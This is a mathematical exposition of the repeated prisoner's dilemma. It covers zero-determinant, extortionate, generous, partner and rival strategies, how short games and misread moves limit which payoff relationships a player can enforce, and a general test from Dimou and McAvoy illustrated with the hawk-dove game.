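On a plot of X's payoff against Y's, every possible pair of long-run payoffs lies in a four-sided region with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). When Y always cooperates, the pair lies on the edge between (3, 3) and (5, 0). When Y always defects, it lies on the edge between (1, 1) and (0, 5). An enforced line runs from one of these edges to the other, so its endpoints are the payoffs against these two opponents. Y can reach any point in between by cooperating with a fixed probability.

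| X's strategy | Line | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always cooperates | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equaliser (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | $s_Y = 2$ | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| Extortionate (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | $s_X-1 = 3(s_Y-1)$ | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| Baseline 2 (7/8, 0, 7/8, 1/8) | $s_X-2 = 2(s_Y-2)$ | 3.25, 2.63 | 0.89, 1.44 |
| Generous (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) | $s_X-3 = 2(s_Y-3)$ | 3, 3 | 0.78, 1.89 |
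| Tit-for-tat (1, 0, 1, 0) | $s_X = s_Y$ | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate after DD only (0, 0, 0, 1) | $2s_X+3s_Y = 10$ | 5, 0 | 0.5, 3 |

X's own payoff can therefore vary widely along her line. An extortionate X who wants 3.73 gets it only if Y cooperates throughout, and Y can hold her to 1 by defecting. She controls how much of his own payoff he loses by doing so. If the line has a positive slope, Y cannot lower her payoff without lowering his own, and he earns most by always cooperating. If the slope is negative, he earns most by always defecting. If she plays an equaliser, his own payoff gives him no reason to do either.

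If Y also uses a zero-determinant strategy, the payoffs have to lie on both lines. Two players might seem able to enforce incompatible lines, but Ueda and Tanaka proved that this is impossible, and that such sets of equations always have a solution. For example, suppose X uses the extortionate strategy above and Y uses the generous one. The two equations are

$$s_X-1 = 3(s_Y-1), \qquad s_Y-3 = 2(s_X-3)$$

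X gets 2.2 and Y gets 1.4. X's gain over 1 is three times Y's, as X enforces, and Y's shortfall from 3 is twice X's, as Y enforces.

When two extortionate players with slope 3 meet, each must gain three times as much as the other above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, which is possible only if both get 1. When two generous players with slope 2 meet, each must lose twice as much as the other relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, so both get 3. A tit-for-tat player enforces equal payoffs, which holds an extortioner to 1 point a round, because that is the only point on the extortioner's line where both payoffs are equal.

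### A discovery in a well-known game

Press found the first of these strategies by accident. As he told it in the Edge discussion, he was searching by computer for stable pairs of memory-one strategies, and his program kept crashing. He eventually noticed that the crashes all lay on a single plane. The program assumed that each player's strategy affects that player's own score, which is false on this plane. Press proved that these strategies form a plane and showed the result to Dyson, a physicist. A day later Dyson sent back the general equations, which also covered the extortionate strategies.

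The result surprised people partly because researchers had studied the game so much. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who co-wrote the 1997 note, wrote on Edge that they had known about equalisers but not about the much larger class. Tit-for-tat, which gives both players the same payoff, was the one familiar strategy that tied the two payoffs together. Press and Dyson point out that anyone who knew only this example might have thought that all such strategies had to be fair.

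The popular lesson of Axelrod's tournaments had also been that fair players do well. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the prisoner's dilemma, argued on Edge that the new result showed the opposite. Quanta Magazine reports that Plotkin admired the mathematics but found the outcome troubling because cooperation is so common in nature.

According to *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015), economists were more sceptical because the Folk Theorem already implied that threats can support very unequal outcomes. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* also notes that one player earns more than the other in most of the equilibria the theorem describes. In the sceptics' view, Press and Dyson had only found memory-one strategies with a similar power.

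Hilbe and colleagues reply that an enforced line, unlike an equilibrium, does not depend on the opponent's motives. That is true of the line, but where the payoffs fall on it can still depend on those motives. X can be sure of a three-to-one split of the gains against any opponent, but she can count on there being gains to split only if Y wants points.

Sigmund and Nowak objected to the words "evolutionary opponent" in the paper's title. They wrote that evolution requires a population, and the opponents in the paper only adapt as individuals. In a population, successful strategies spread, so extortioners increasingly meet one another and then earn no more than players who always defect.

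## Memory-one strategies that guarantee limits instead of exact lines

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, generous tit-for-tat enforces no line, but no opponent can average more than 3 against it. Grim enforces no line either, but no opponent can outscore it in the long run. X often needs only a limit like this, either to make Y lose by refusing to cooperate or to avoid exploitation by keeping him from scoring more than she does. Hilbe and colleagues worked out which memory-one strategies give each guarantee against every opponent.

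### Partners and rivals

A nice strategy is never the first to defect. A partner strategy for player X is a nice strategy that leaves Y with less than R whenever X gets less than R. The two payoffs never add up to more than 2R, so Y could get more than R only if X got less than R, and a partner strategy rules out that combination. Y gets exactly R only if both players cooperate in practically every round. Two players with partner strategies therefore earn R each, and neither can gain by switching.

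A mild partner strategy gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It keeps Y from getting more than R, but he may be able to get R while X gets less. In that case, he can refuse to cooperate without lowering his own payoff, even though this lowers hers.

A rival strategy, such as always defect, guarantees that X's payoff is at least as high as Y's, but it does not guarantee that either payoff is high.

### Deriving the partner condition

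Take the endless game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A nice X always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so the CC term drops out of Akin's identity:

$$(1-p_{CD})\,v_{CD} = p_{DC}\,v_{DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{DD}$$

Compared with steady cooperation, Y gains 2 points in a CD round, loses 3 in a DC round and loses 2 in a DD round:

$$s_Y - 3 = 2v_{CD} - 3v_{DC} - 2v_{DD}$$

Y would like many CD rounds, but the identity ties their number to the DC and DD rounds that follow. Multiplying the second equation by $1-p_{CD}$ and substituting the first gives

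$$(1-p_{CD})(s_Y-3) = \big[2p_{DC}-3(1-p_{CD})\big]\,v_{DC} + \big[2p_{DD}-2(1-p_{CD})\big]\,v_{DD}$$

If both brackets are zero, Y always gets exactly 3. This happens for the equaliser (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3). For most other strategies, Y's payoff depends on $v_{DC}$ and $v_{DD}$, which he can influence. But these frequencies cannot be negative. If both brackets are negative, Y gets less than 3 unless DC and DD practically never occur, and the identity then rules out CD as well. X's strategy is therefore a partner strategy if

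$$3p_{CD} + 2p_{DC} < 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{CD} + p_{DD} < 1$$

The conditions are also necessary, because Y can play so that only one bracket affects his payoff. If he always defects, DC never occurs and only the second bracket matters. If he defects only after mutual cooperation, DD never occurs and only the first bracket matters. Akin, who calls partner strategies "good", showed that X need only check these two replies. If her strategy fails, one of these replies gets Y at least 3 points while X gets less.

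For general payoffs and games that may end, Hilbe and colleagues give the conditions

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta(T-R)\,p_{DC} + (1-\delta)(T-R) &< \delta(R-S)(1-p_{CD})\\
\delta(T-R)\,p_{DD} + (1-\delta)(T-R) &< \delta(R-P)(1-p_{CD})
\end{aligned}$$

The added term (1 − δ)(T − R) is there because Y gains from defecting before X can respond, and the game may end before X gets the chance. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the conditions become $3p_{CD}+2p_{DC} < 5-2/\delta$ and $p_{CD}+p_{DD} < 2-1/\delta$. Mild partner strategies satisfy the same conditions with "at most" in place of "less than".

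For the infinitely repeated donation game without errors, *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) derives $p_{CD} \le 1-\frac{c}{b}\,p_{DC}$ and $p_{CD} \le 1-\frac{c}{b-c}\,p_{DD}$ for players who move at different times. The formulas above give the same limits for simultaneous moves.

### Which strategies are partners

The table applies the two conditions to the endless game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

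| Strategy | $3p_{CD}+2p_{DC}$ (must be below 3) | $p_{CD}+p_{DD}$ (must be below 1) | Partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgives 1/4 | 2.75 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgives 1/3 | 3 | 0.67 | Mild only |
| Generous zero-determinant (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 1 | Mild only |
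| Always cooperate | 5 | 2 | No |

Grim has the lowest possible values in both columns. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that if grim is not a partner strategy in a game, no memory-one strategy is. Grim is a partner strategy when δ is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here.

Tit-for-tat deters a single defection only if δ is above 2/3. If Y defects once and then cooperates forever, he gains 2 points in that round and loses 3 in the next, if there is one. At δ = 0.6 the expected loss is 1.8 points, so Y gains by defecting. If X forgives with probability q, the expected loss falls to 3δ(1 − q), so q must be below 1 − 2/(3δ) to deter the defection. In the game that ends when a die shows six, δ is 5/6, so X must forgive fewer than one defection in five.

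Win-stay lose-shift sits exactly on the boundary. Putting its probabilities into the equation for Y's payoff gives

$$s_Y = 3 - 3v_{DC}$$

Y scores less than X only in rounds where Y cooperates and X defects, so if Y never cooperates, he never scores less than X. He then alternates between 5 points and 1, which averages 3, as much as he would get by cooperating, while X averages only half a point.

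The tie arises because T + P equals 2R with these payoffs. Akin notes that win-stay lose-shift is a partner strategy in the endless game whenever T + P is below 2R, so raising the reward from 3 to 3.1 would be enough. In the donation game, this condition requires the benefit to be more than twice the cost. With Sigmund's cost of 5 dollars and benefit of 15, win-stay lose-shift is a partner strategy for any δ above 1/2.

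With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the strategy (1, 0, 0, 1), known as win-stay, lose-shift, isn't even a mild partner strategy in a game that may end. If X opens with cooperation, a constant defector alternates between 5 and 1, starting with 5, so he averages (5 + δ)/(1 + δ), which is above 3 for every δ below 1. X can fix this by cooperating slightly less often after mutual defection. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0.9), opening with cooperation, is a partner strategy for δ above 10/11, and in the endless game a constant defector gets 2.89 against it.

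A partner strategy limits Y's payoff but guarantees X little if Y refuses to cooperate. X can also get more than 3. In an example of Akin's, X plays grim and Y defects once, then cooperates forever, so Y averages 0 a round and X averages 5. Generous zero-determinant strategies rule this out because their line keeps both players at or below 3. Hilbe and colleagues show that these are exactly the zero-determinant strategies that are partners and never outscore the opponent.

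### Which strategies are rivals

If X sometimes cooperates after mutual defection, a constant defector outscores her. A rival therefore needs $p_{DD}=0$. In a game that may end, she must also defect in the first round, since a constant defector would otherwise outscore her in that round and stay ahead.

Y has another way to get ahead. After mutual defection, he can cooperate once, which gives X 5 points, and then defect while she returns the favour. She cooperates in the next round with probability $p_{DC}$, and after each round in which he exploits her she cooperates again with probability $p_{CD}$. For each round he gives away, he can expect $p_{DC}/(1-p_{CD})$ rounds in return. X never falls behind in the long run if this is at most 1, that is, if

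$$p_{CD}+p_{DC} \le 1$$

In a game that may end, the condition is δ($p_{CD}+p_{DC}$) ≤ 1.

Akin's identity shows that no cleverer plan can beat her. With $p_{DD}=0$, the identity for the endless game is

$$p_{DC}\,v_{DC} = (1-p_{CC})\,v_{CC} + (1-p_{CD})\,v_{CD}$$

The left side is at most $(1-p_{CD})\,v_{DC}$, and the right side is at least $(1-p_{CD})\,v_{CD}$. Therefore, if $p_{CD}$ is below 1, DC occurs at least as often as CD, and X scores at least as much as Y.

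In *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wang and Lin (2017) proved the same conditions for the endless game by comparing determinants. They calculated that half of all strategies with $p_{DD}=0$ satisfy them. The exceptions they found have $p_{CD}=1$. For example, a player who always repeats her own last move loses to a defector if she opens with C, but nobody outscores her if she opens with D. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) separates these cases by calling a memory-one strategy unbeatable only if its guarantee holds for all opening moves.

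Every extortionate strategy is a rival strategy in the endless game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its $p_{CD}$ and $p_{DC}$ sum to 1 − 3φ(χ − 1), which is never above 1. For the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), the sum is 10/13. An extortionate strategy with a slope above 1 is not a partner strategy, because X sometimes defects after mutual cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat are not rival strategies, because both can cooperate after mutual defection.

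### Being both at once

In a game that may end, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner has to open with cooperation and a rival with defection. In the endless game without errors, the opening round does not affect the average payoff, and some strategies are both. These strategies open with C and have the form (1, a, b, 0), with a + b at most 1 and a below 1. Tit-for-tat and grim are two of them.

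*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* calls such strategies friendly rivals and explains why errors are a problem for them. X has to forgive Y's accidental defections and punish his deliberate ones, but she cannot tell which are which.

Suppose two players using (1, a, b, 0) are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the player who cooperated cooperates again with probability a, and the one who defected cooperates with probability b. Both cooperate with probability ab, and both defect with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The second probability minus the first is 1 − a − b, which is at least 0 under the rival condition. If only one player cooperates, the same probabilities apply to the following round. So a mistake is at least as likely to end in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation.

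A slip during mutual defection has the same effect. The two copies therefore spend at most half of all rounds in mutual cooperation, however rare errors are. Two tit-for-tat players need a second slip to leave the cycle of retaliation, and they spend a quarter of the time in mutual cooperation. A partner strategy that tolerates errors should keep the share of rounds spent in mutual cooperation close to 1.

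For deterministic strategies, the conclusion also follows from checking the only three that nearly always cooperate with a copy of themselves when errors are rare. Always cooperate and win-stay lose-shift have $p_{DD}=1$, and (1, 1, 1, 0) has $p_{CD}+p_{DC}=2$, so none is a rival strategy.

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched for deterministic strategies in this overlap that also exploit unconditional cooperators, and found none with a memory of one round or less. *Five rules for friendly rivalry* reports that even without this extra requirement, the overlap contains no memory-one strategies, though it does contain 8 of the 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies.

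### All symmetric equilibria among reactive strategies

Partner strategies support cooperation, but other strategies also form equilibria with copies of themselves. Lesigang and colleagues (2026) identified every reactive strategy that does so in infinitely repeated additive games with any finite number of actions.

Each equilibrium belongs to a set of moves, the ones that two copies of the strategy use against each other in the long run. X's strategy is an equilibrium with itself if it meets these conditions for some set:

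- After any move in the set, X replies only with moves in the set.
- An opponent who repeats one move from the set forever earns the same whichever of them he picks.
- An opponent who repeats a move outside the set earns no more than that.

If the long-run outcome depends on the opening, the players must also open in a way that keeps play within the set. The donation game has two moves and so three possible sets. With a cost of 5 dollars and a benefit of 15, they give these equilibria:

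| Moves in the set | X's chance of cooperating | Each player's payoff against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 after C, at most 2/3 after D | 10 |
| D | 0 after D, at most 1/3 after C | 0 |
| C and D | Higher by exactly 1/3 after C than after D | Between 0 and 10 |

The strategies in the first row are partner strategies, including the mild one that forgives exactly two defections in three. Those in the last row are equalisers.

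The proof uses the result that an opponent who ignores the past can stand in for any opponent of a reactive X. Y's payoff is therefore a weighted average of what he would earn by repeating each single move forever. The same is true of a copy of X playing against X, so the copy can get the highest possible payoff only if it never uses a move that earns less when repeated. There is therefore no need to calculate how X fares against herself. By the same argument, any opponent who uses only moves in the set does as well as possible, however long his memory and whatever order he plays them in.

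The conditions are still easy to check with more moves. Suppose players can donate a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, a smaller benefit of 2 at a cost of 0.5, or nothing. Full cooperation earns each player 2 a round. X can keep it in equilibrium by always answering a full donation with a full donation, provided that the benefit she gives Y in reply averages at most 2.5 after a small donation and at most 2 after none. If the middle move harmed the other player, X could use it as punishment, which would make full cooperation easier to sustain, but no equilibrium could consist of punishment alone.

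The theorem covers only pairs in which both players use the same reactive strategy. It therefore does not cover tit-for-tat paired with generous tit-for-tat, although the two are also in equilibrium with each other in the donation game above if both players open with cooperation. It also excludes grim and win-stay lose-shift, which are not reactive, and the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which is not additive.

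## How short games and mistaken observations reduce control

X enforces a line by compensating in each round for the result of the last one. If Y has just earned more than the line allows, X becomes less likely to cooperate. If the game can end after any round, X may not get the chance to compensate. If she misreads Y's move, she compensates for something that didn't happen. Both problems shrink the set of lines she can enforce.

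### Corrections that come too late

In an endless game, the equaliser (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) holds Y at exactly 2 points a round. Suppose X uses it in the game that ends when a die shows six, and opens with cooperation. Y then averages 2.5 points a round if he always defects and 2.21 if he always cooperates. When Y gets more than 2 points in a round, X compensates by being less likely to cooperate in the next, but one time in six the game ends first.

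She can fix this by reacting more strongly and choosing the right opening. If she tosses a coin in the first round and then plays (4/5, 1/5, 1/2, 1/5), Y again averages exactly 2, whatever he does. After a round in which she cooperated, his defection now lowers her chance of cooperating by 0.6 instead of 0.5, which is 6/5 as much and offsets the one missing round in six. But probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how strongly she can react. According to Dimou and McAvoy, there is a minimum game length because X has too few chances to correct deviations in shorter games.

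### The opening move

In a game that may end, the identity for long-run play also contains $p_0$, X's chance of opening with cooperation. The mixture $\delta p_{CC} + (1-\delta)p_0$ takes the place of $p_{CC}$, and the other three probabilities change in the same way. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, X enforces a line with baseline κ and slope χ if

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta p_{CC}+(1-\delta)p_0 &= 1-\varphi(\chi-1)(3-\kappa)\\
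\delta p_{CD}+(1-\delta)p_0 &= 1-\varphi\,[\kappa+\chi(5-\kappa)]\\
\delta p_{DC}+(1-\delta)p_0 &= \varphi\,[5-\kappa+\chi\kappa]\\
\delta p_{DD}+(1-\delta)p_0 &= \varphi(\chi-1)(\kappa-1)
\end{aligned}$$

For an extortionate strategy, κ is 1 and the last line is zero, so both $p_{DD}$ and $p_0$ must be zero. For a generous strategy, κ is 3 and the first line is 1, so both $p_{CC}$ and $p_0$ must be 1. As Ichinose and Masuda note, an extortioner is therefore never the first to cooperate, and a generous player is never the first to defect. In the endless game, neither strategy required a particular first move.

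### The shortest game for a given slope

Two subtractions give the minimum continuation probability for a line with a positive slope. Subtracting the last equation from the first gives

$$\delta\,(p_{CC}-p_{DD}) = 1-2\varphi(\chi-1)$$

The left side is at most δ, so φ must be at least $(1-\delta)/(2(\chi-1))$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\delta\,(p_{CC}-p_{CD}) = \varphi(2\chi+3)$$

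so φ can be at most $\delta/(2\chi+3)$. X has to react strongly enough to correct imbalances before the game ends, but no more strongly than probabilities allow. Both conditions can hold only if

$$\delta \;\ge\; \delta_{min} = \frac{2\chi+3}{4\chi+1} = 1-\frac{2(\chi-1)}{4\chi+1}$$

A slope of 2 requires δ to be at least 7/9, an expected length of 4.5 rounds. A slope of 3 requires at least 9/13, or 3.25 rounds. As the slope grows, the minimum δ falls towards 1/2, or two rounds.

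The baseline κ cancels in both subtractions, so an extortioner and a generous player with the same slope need equally long games. Ichinose and Masuda found this for baselines of 1 and 3, and Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, extended it to every baseline in between. At the minimum for a slope of 3, X can even use the same four probabilities, (1, 0, 7/9, 0), for every baseline and change only her opening:

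| X's opening | Baseline | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always cooperates | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Toss a coin | 2 | 3.36, 2.45 | 0.85, 1.62 |
| Defect | 1 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

A slope of 1 would need δ = 1, so no memory-one strategy makes the two payoffs exactly equal in a game that may end. If X plays tit-for-tat and Y cooperates in a share y of the rounds, weighted by how likely each round is to take place, then

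$$s_X - s_Y = 5(1-\delta)(y-p_0)$$

In the game that ends when the die shows a six, a constant defector scores 5/6 of a point more per round than a tit-for-tat player who opens with cooperation. The gap shrinks to 0.05 points if the game lasts 100 rounds on average, and it disappears only if the game never ends.

### Short games force steep slopes

Solving the formula for the slope shows that the smallest slope X can enforce at a given δ is (3 − δ)/(4δ − 2). The last column shows what Y earns by always cooperating with an extortioner who uses that slope.

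| δ | Expected rounds | Smallest positive slope | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 | 2.97 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 | 2.68 |
| 5/6 | 6 | 1.63 | 2.45 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 12.25 | 1.26 |

In a short game, X can enforce only harsh extortion. When the expected length is 2.5 rounds, the mildest extortion she can enforce gives her six points of gain for each point Y gains. Y then gets only half a point a round more than the 1 point he can guarantee himself by always defecting.

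Below the limit of 1/2, even grim cannot keep Y cooperating, and X has no harsher response to a defection than grim's. For general payoffs, Ichinose and Masuda give the threshold

$$\delta_c = \max\left\{\frac{T-R}{T-P},\ \frac{P-S}{R-S}\right\}$$

Equalisers exist at or above this value, while extortionate and generous strategies exist only above it. In the donation game, both fractions equal c/b, so the threshold is 1/3 when the cost is 5 dollars and the benefit is 15.

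The range of payoffs that X can set for Y stays the same as the game gets shorter, until she loses control completely. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the range is 1 to 3 for every δ down to 1/2, and below that X can't set Y's payoff at all. At δ = 1/2, only one set of response probabilities works, (1, 0, 1/2, 0), and X's probability $p_0$ of cooperating in the first round fixes Y's payoff at $1+2p_0$.

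Strategies that cooperate with the same probability in every round still enforce lines below the threshold, because they never need to correct anything, but these lines all have negative slopes. To prove that only these strategies and the zero-determinant strategies enforce a line, Ichinose and Masuda began with opponents who always cooperate or always defect after an arbitrary first move. If X enforces a line, all the resulting payoffs must lie on it, which gives four equations with two families of solutions. The first family consists of the zero-determinant strategies. To narrow down the second, they added opponents who play (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The only strategies in the second family that still enforced a line were those that cooperate with the same probability in every round, including the first.

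### When X misreads Y's moves

So far, X has always known what Y did. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) drops this assumption. In its model, each player sees only a signal of the other's move, which is sometimes wrong, and doesn't know what signal the other saw. A player's points depend on her own move and her signal, so if she cooperates and sees a defection, she gets S even if the other player cooperated. Her score therefore gives her no more information about the other player's move than her signal does.

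Let η be the chance that X misreads a move. After both players cooperate, she sees cooperation with probability 1 − η and otherwise believes that Y defected. Her actual chance of cooperating next is then

$$(1-\eta)\,p_{CC} + \eta\,p_{CD}$$

and the chances after the other outcomes are similar mixtures. These mixtures now have to take the values in the formulas for the line. How often Y misreads her moves changes the average payoffs but not what she has to do to enforce a line between them.

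Extortion with the baseline at P is impossible in this model because it requires X never to cooperate after mutual defection. Since she sometimes mistakes Y's defection for cooperation, she would also have to defect after any round in which she defected and saw him cooperate. She would then never cooperate after defecting, but the line requires her to do so sometimes. Generosity with the baseline at R fails for the mirror-image reason. If X sometimes defects or cooperates by accident, the effect is similar, because her chance of cooperating can then never be exactly 0 or 1.

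X can still enforce a steep line if she moves the baseline. Suppose she misreads one move in ten, and the payoffs, averaged over misreadings, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. For a slope of 3 in an endless game, the baseline must lie between 1.44 and 2.44. The strategy (0.92, 0.47, 0.35, 0) sets it at 1.44. If Y always cooperates, she gets 3.57 and he gets 2.15. If he always defects, she gets 0.93 and he gets 1.27. Hao and colleagues call this weak extortion, because X gains more than Y from any improvement but can end up with less than he does.

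Mamiya and colleagues combined misreading with games that may end. Their formulas give these limits when the averaged payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Chance of misreading a move | Payoffs X can set for Y | Smallest δ for doing so | Smallest positive slope, endless game | Smallest positive slope, δ = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.63 |
| 1% | 1.01 to 2.98 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 1.72 |
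| 5% | 1.06 to 2.89 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 1.13 to 2.75 | 0.61 | 1.77 | 3.22 |
| 20% | 1.33 to 2.33 | 0.77 | 4.33 | 16 |

If X misreads more than two moves in seven, she can neither fix Y's payoff nor enforce any line with a positive slope. Short games and misread moves also make each other worse. If X misreads 20% of moves, she can enforce a slope of 4.33 in an endless game, but the smallest slope she can enforce in a game of six expected rounds is 16. At that slope, Y gains almost nothing by cooperating.

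Hao and colleagues concluded that zero-determinant strategies are highly robust to errors, whereas Mamiya and colleagues thought they would be difficult to use in practice because real interactions are noisy. Which view fits depends mostly on the error rate. With 1% of moves misread, X loses very little, and an extortioner with a slope of 3 needs to raise her baseline only from 1 to about 1.04.

### Equalisers and tit-for-tat under errors

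Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, showed that errors do not allow any new kind of strategy to enforce a line in an endless game. For X to enforce one, Press and Dyson's determinant must be zero against every Y. This happens only if X's column matches the column of payoffs, which makes her strategy zero-determinant, or if all four of her probabilities are equal, which makes it unconditional.

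In their examples, the payoffs before errors are 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, as in Sigmund's donation game with units of ten dollars. Without errors, the equaliser (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3) holds Y at 5 dollars a round. If X misreads one move in ten, she can hold Y at the same payoff with (0.80, 0.37, 0.63, 0.20). The difference between her probability of cooperating after she sees Y cooperate and after she sees Y defect grows from 0.33 to 0.43, because she needs to react more strongly to less reliable signals.

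Tit-for-tat usually stops enforcing a line once X misreads moves. In the donation game it still enforces one, but the payoffs are no longer equal. These are the averages in dollars per round:

| Chance of misreading a move | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always cooperates | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| 10% | 9, 7.30 | 1, 2.70 |
| 30% | 7, 3.70 | 3, 6.30 |

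When the players misread 10% of moves, X sometimes punishes a cooperator and sometimes rewards a defector. Y still earns more by cooperating, but his advantage falls from $10 to $4.60. With 30% errors, he earns more by defecting, and the slope of the line is negative. The switch happens at an error rate of about 21%. Errors weaken the link between Y's cooperation and his reward at two points, since X may misread his move and he may then misread her reply.

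## A test for which payoff relationships can be enforced in any game

The limits described so far come from requiring that four probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a method that works only for games with two moves. Dimou and McAvoy found a test for any two-player game with a finite number of moves. It covers strategies of every memory length, and X can apply it without first finding a strategy.

### One move that raises, one that lowers

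Write the relationship X wants as a quantity g that has to average zero. If she wants to gain three times as much as Y above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, g is her points minus 1, minus three times his points minus 1. In a long enough game, X can enforce the relationship exactly when she has both of these:

- a move that keeps g at or above zero whatever Y does
- a move that keeps g at or below zero whatever Y does

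Either move may be random, such as a coin toss, in which case g stands for its expected value. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the three-to-one split gives these values of g:

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | −4 | −13 |
| **X defects** | 7 | 0 |

Defecting never lowers the running total of g, and cooperating always lowers it. So X could defect whenever the total is zero or less and cooperate whenever it is positive. The total then stays between −13 and 7 forever, and its average per round goes to zero. (X doesn't need to keep a total, since the extortionate strategies with slope 3 do the same job with one round of memory.)

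If X lacks one of the two moves, Y can break the relationship. For example, X cannot make Y gain three times as much as she does, because if he always cooperates, 3 times her gain minus his is 4 or 13 in every round and so cannot average zero. In general, Y may need to vary his reply from round to round, depending on how likely X is to make each move.

### The interval of possible averages

Suppose X wants g to average some number K instead of zero. Her lowering move must then keep g at or below K, and her raising move must keep it at or above K. Choosing the best move for each purpose gives

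$$\min_x \max_y\, g(x,y) \;\le\; K \;\le\; \max_x \min_y\, g(x,y)$$

where x runs over all of X's moves, including random ones. Dimou and McAvoy point out that linear programming can find both ends quickly, even in games with many moves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if X cooperates with probability p, her own payoff is 5 − 2p when Y cooperates and 1 − p when he defects. The larger payoff, 5 − 2p, has a minimum of 3 at p = 1, and 1 − p has a maximum of 1 at p = 0. Any value at which X could fix her own payoff would have to be at least 3 and at most 1, which confirms that she cannot fix it.

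Y's payoff is 3p if he cooperates and 1 + 4p if he defects. The payoff from defecting is always larger, and its lowest value is 1, at p = 0. The highest value of the payoff from cooperating is 3, at p = 1. X can therefore fix Y's payoff anywhere from 1 to 3, the same range, P to R, that the algebra for memory-one strategies gave.

### How long the game must last

Let g lie between a and A after X's raising move, and between b and B after her lowering move. The two moves are enough to enforce the relationship if

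$$\delta \;\ge\; 1-\frac{a-B}{\max\{A-B,\ a-b\}}$$

For the three-to-one split, a = 0, A = 7, b = −13 and B = −4. The limit is 1 − 4/13 = 9/13, the same as the minimum found earlier for memory-one strategies.

X should pick the two moves that make this limit as low as possible, and random moves are sometimes best. In an example by Dimou and McAvoy, g is 4 or 1 after X's first move, depending on Y, and −1 or 0 after her second. If she uses these two moves, the game must last at least 4 rounds on average. If she replaces the first move with a coin toss between the two, g averages 1.5 or 0.5, and an average of 3 rounds is enough.

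If a equals B, the relationship requires an endless game. This is the usual situation when X wants both players to earn the same in a symmetric game, where both have the same moves and payoffs. X always has a move that does at least as well as Y's on average and another that does no better, but none that guarantees her a lead or a deficit. She can therefore equalise payoffs in every symmetric game that never ends. In a game that may end, she can do so only if some fixed way of randomising works in every round. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, she can choose each move with probability 1/3.

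### Fixing one's own payoff

X can fix her own payoff in some games. Dimou and McAvoy give an example in which one of her two moves gets her −1 or −2, depending on Y's move, and the other gets her 1 or 2. The interval runs from −1 to 1. If she tosses a fair coin in every round, she averages 0 whatever Y does.

The highest payoff at which X can fix herself is the most she can guarantee in a single round, which game theorists call her security level. In this game it is 1. She could also guarantee an average of at least 1 by playing her second move every time, so fixing her payoff never gets her more than she could guarantee anyway. To fix her payoff, she also needs a way to give up points when Y is generous. A player in the prisoner's dilemma, where the security level is also 1, has no way to do this.

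If the interval is not empty, the lowest payoff X can set for Y is likewise Y's security level. This equals the payoff for mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in every game.

### Hawks and doves

In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for food worth 2 points. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks lose a combined 4 points in the fight over it. The table lists X's payoff first.

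| | Y plays dove | Y plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **X plays hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

The interval for Y's payoff runs from 0 to 1. X cannot hold Y's payoff to −1, which is what he gets when both play hawk, because he can play dove and get at least 0. For X's own payoff, the lower end is 1 and the upper end is 0, so the interval is empty again.

To fix Y's payoff at 1 in an endless game, X can play dove after any round in which both players made the same move and choose her move by a coin toss after any other round. If Y always plays dove, both soon get 1 in every round. If he always plays hawk, X plays dove in two thirds of the rounds, so Y still averages 1 while she averages −1/3. To fix his payoff at 1/2, she can choose by a coin toss in every round, which works in a game of any length. Every other payoff she can fix for Y requires δ to be at least 1/2.

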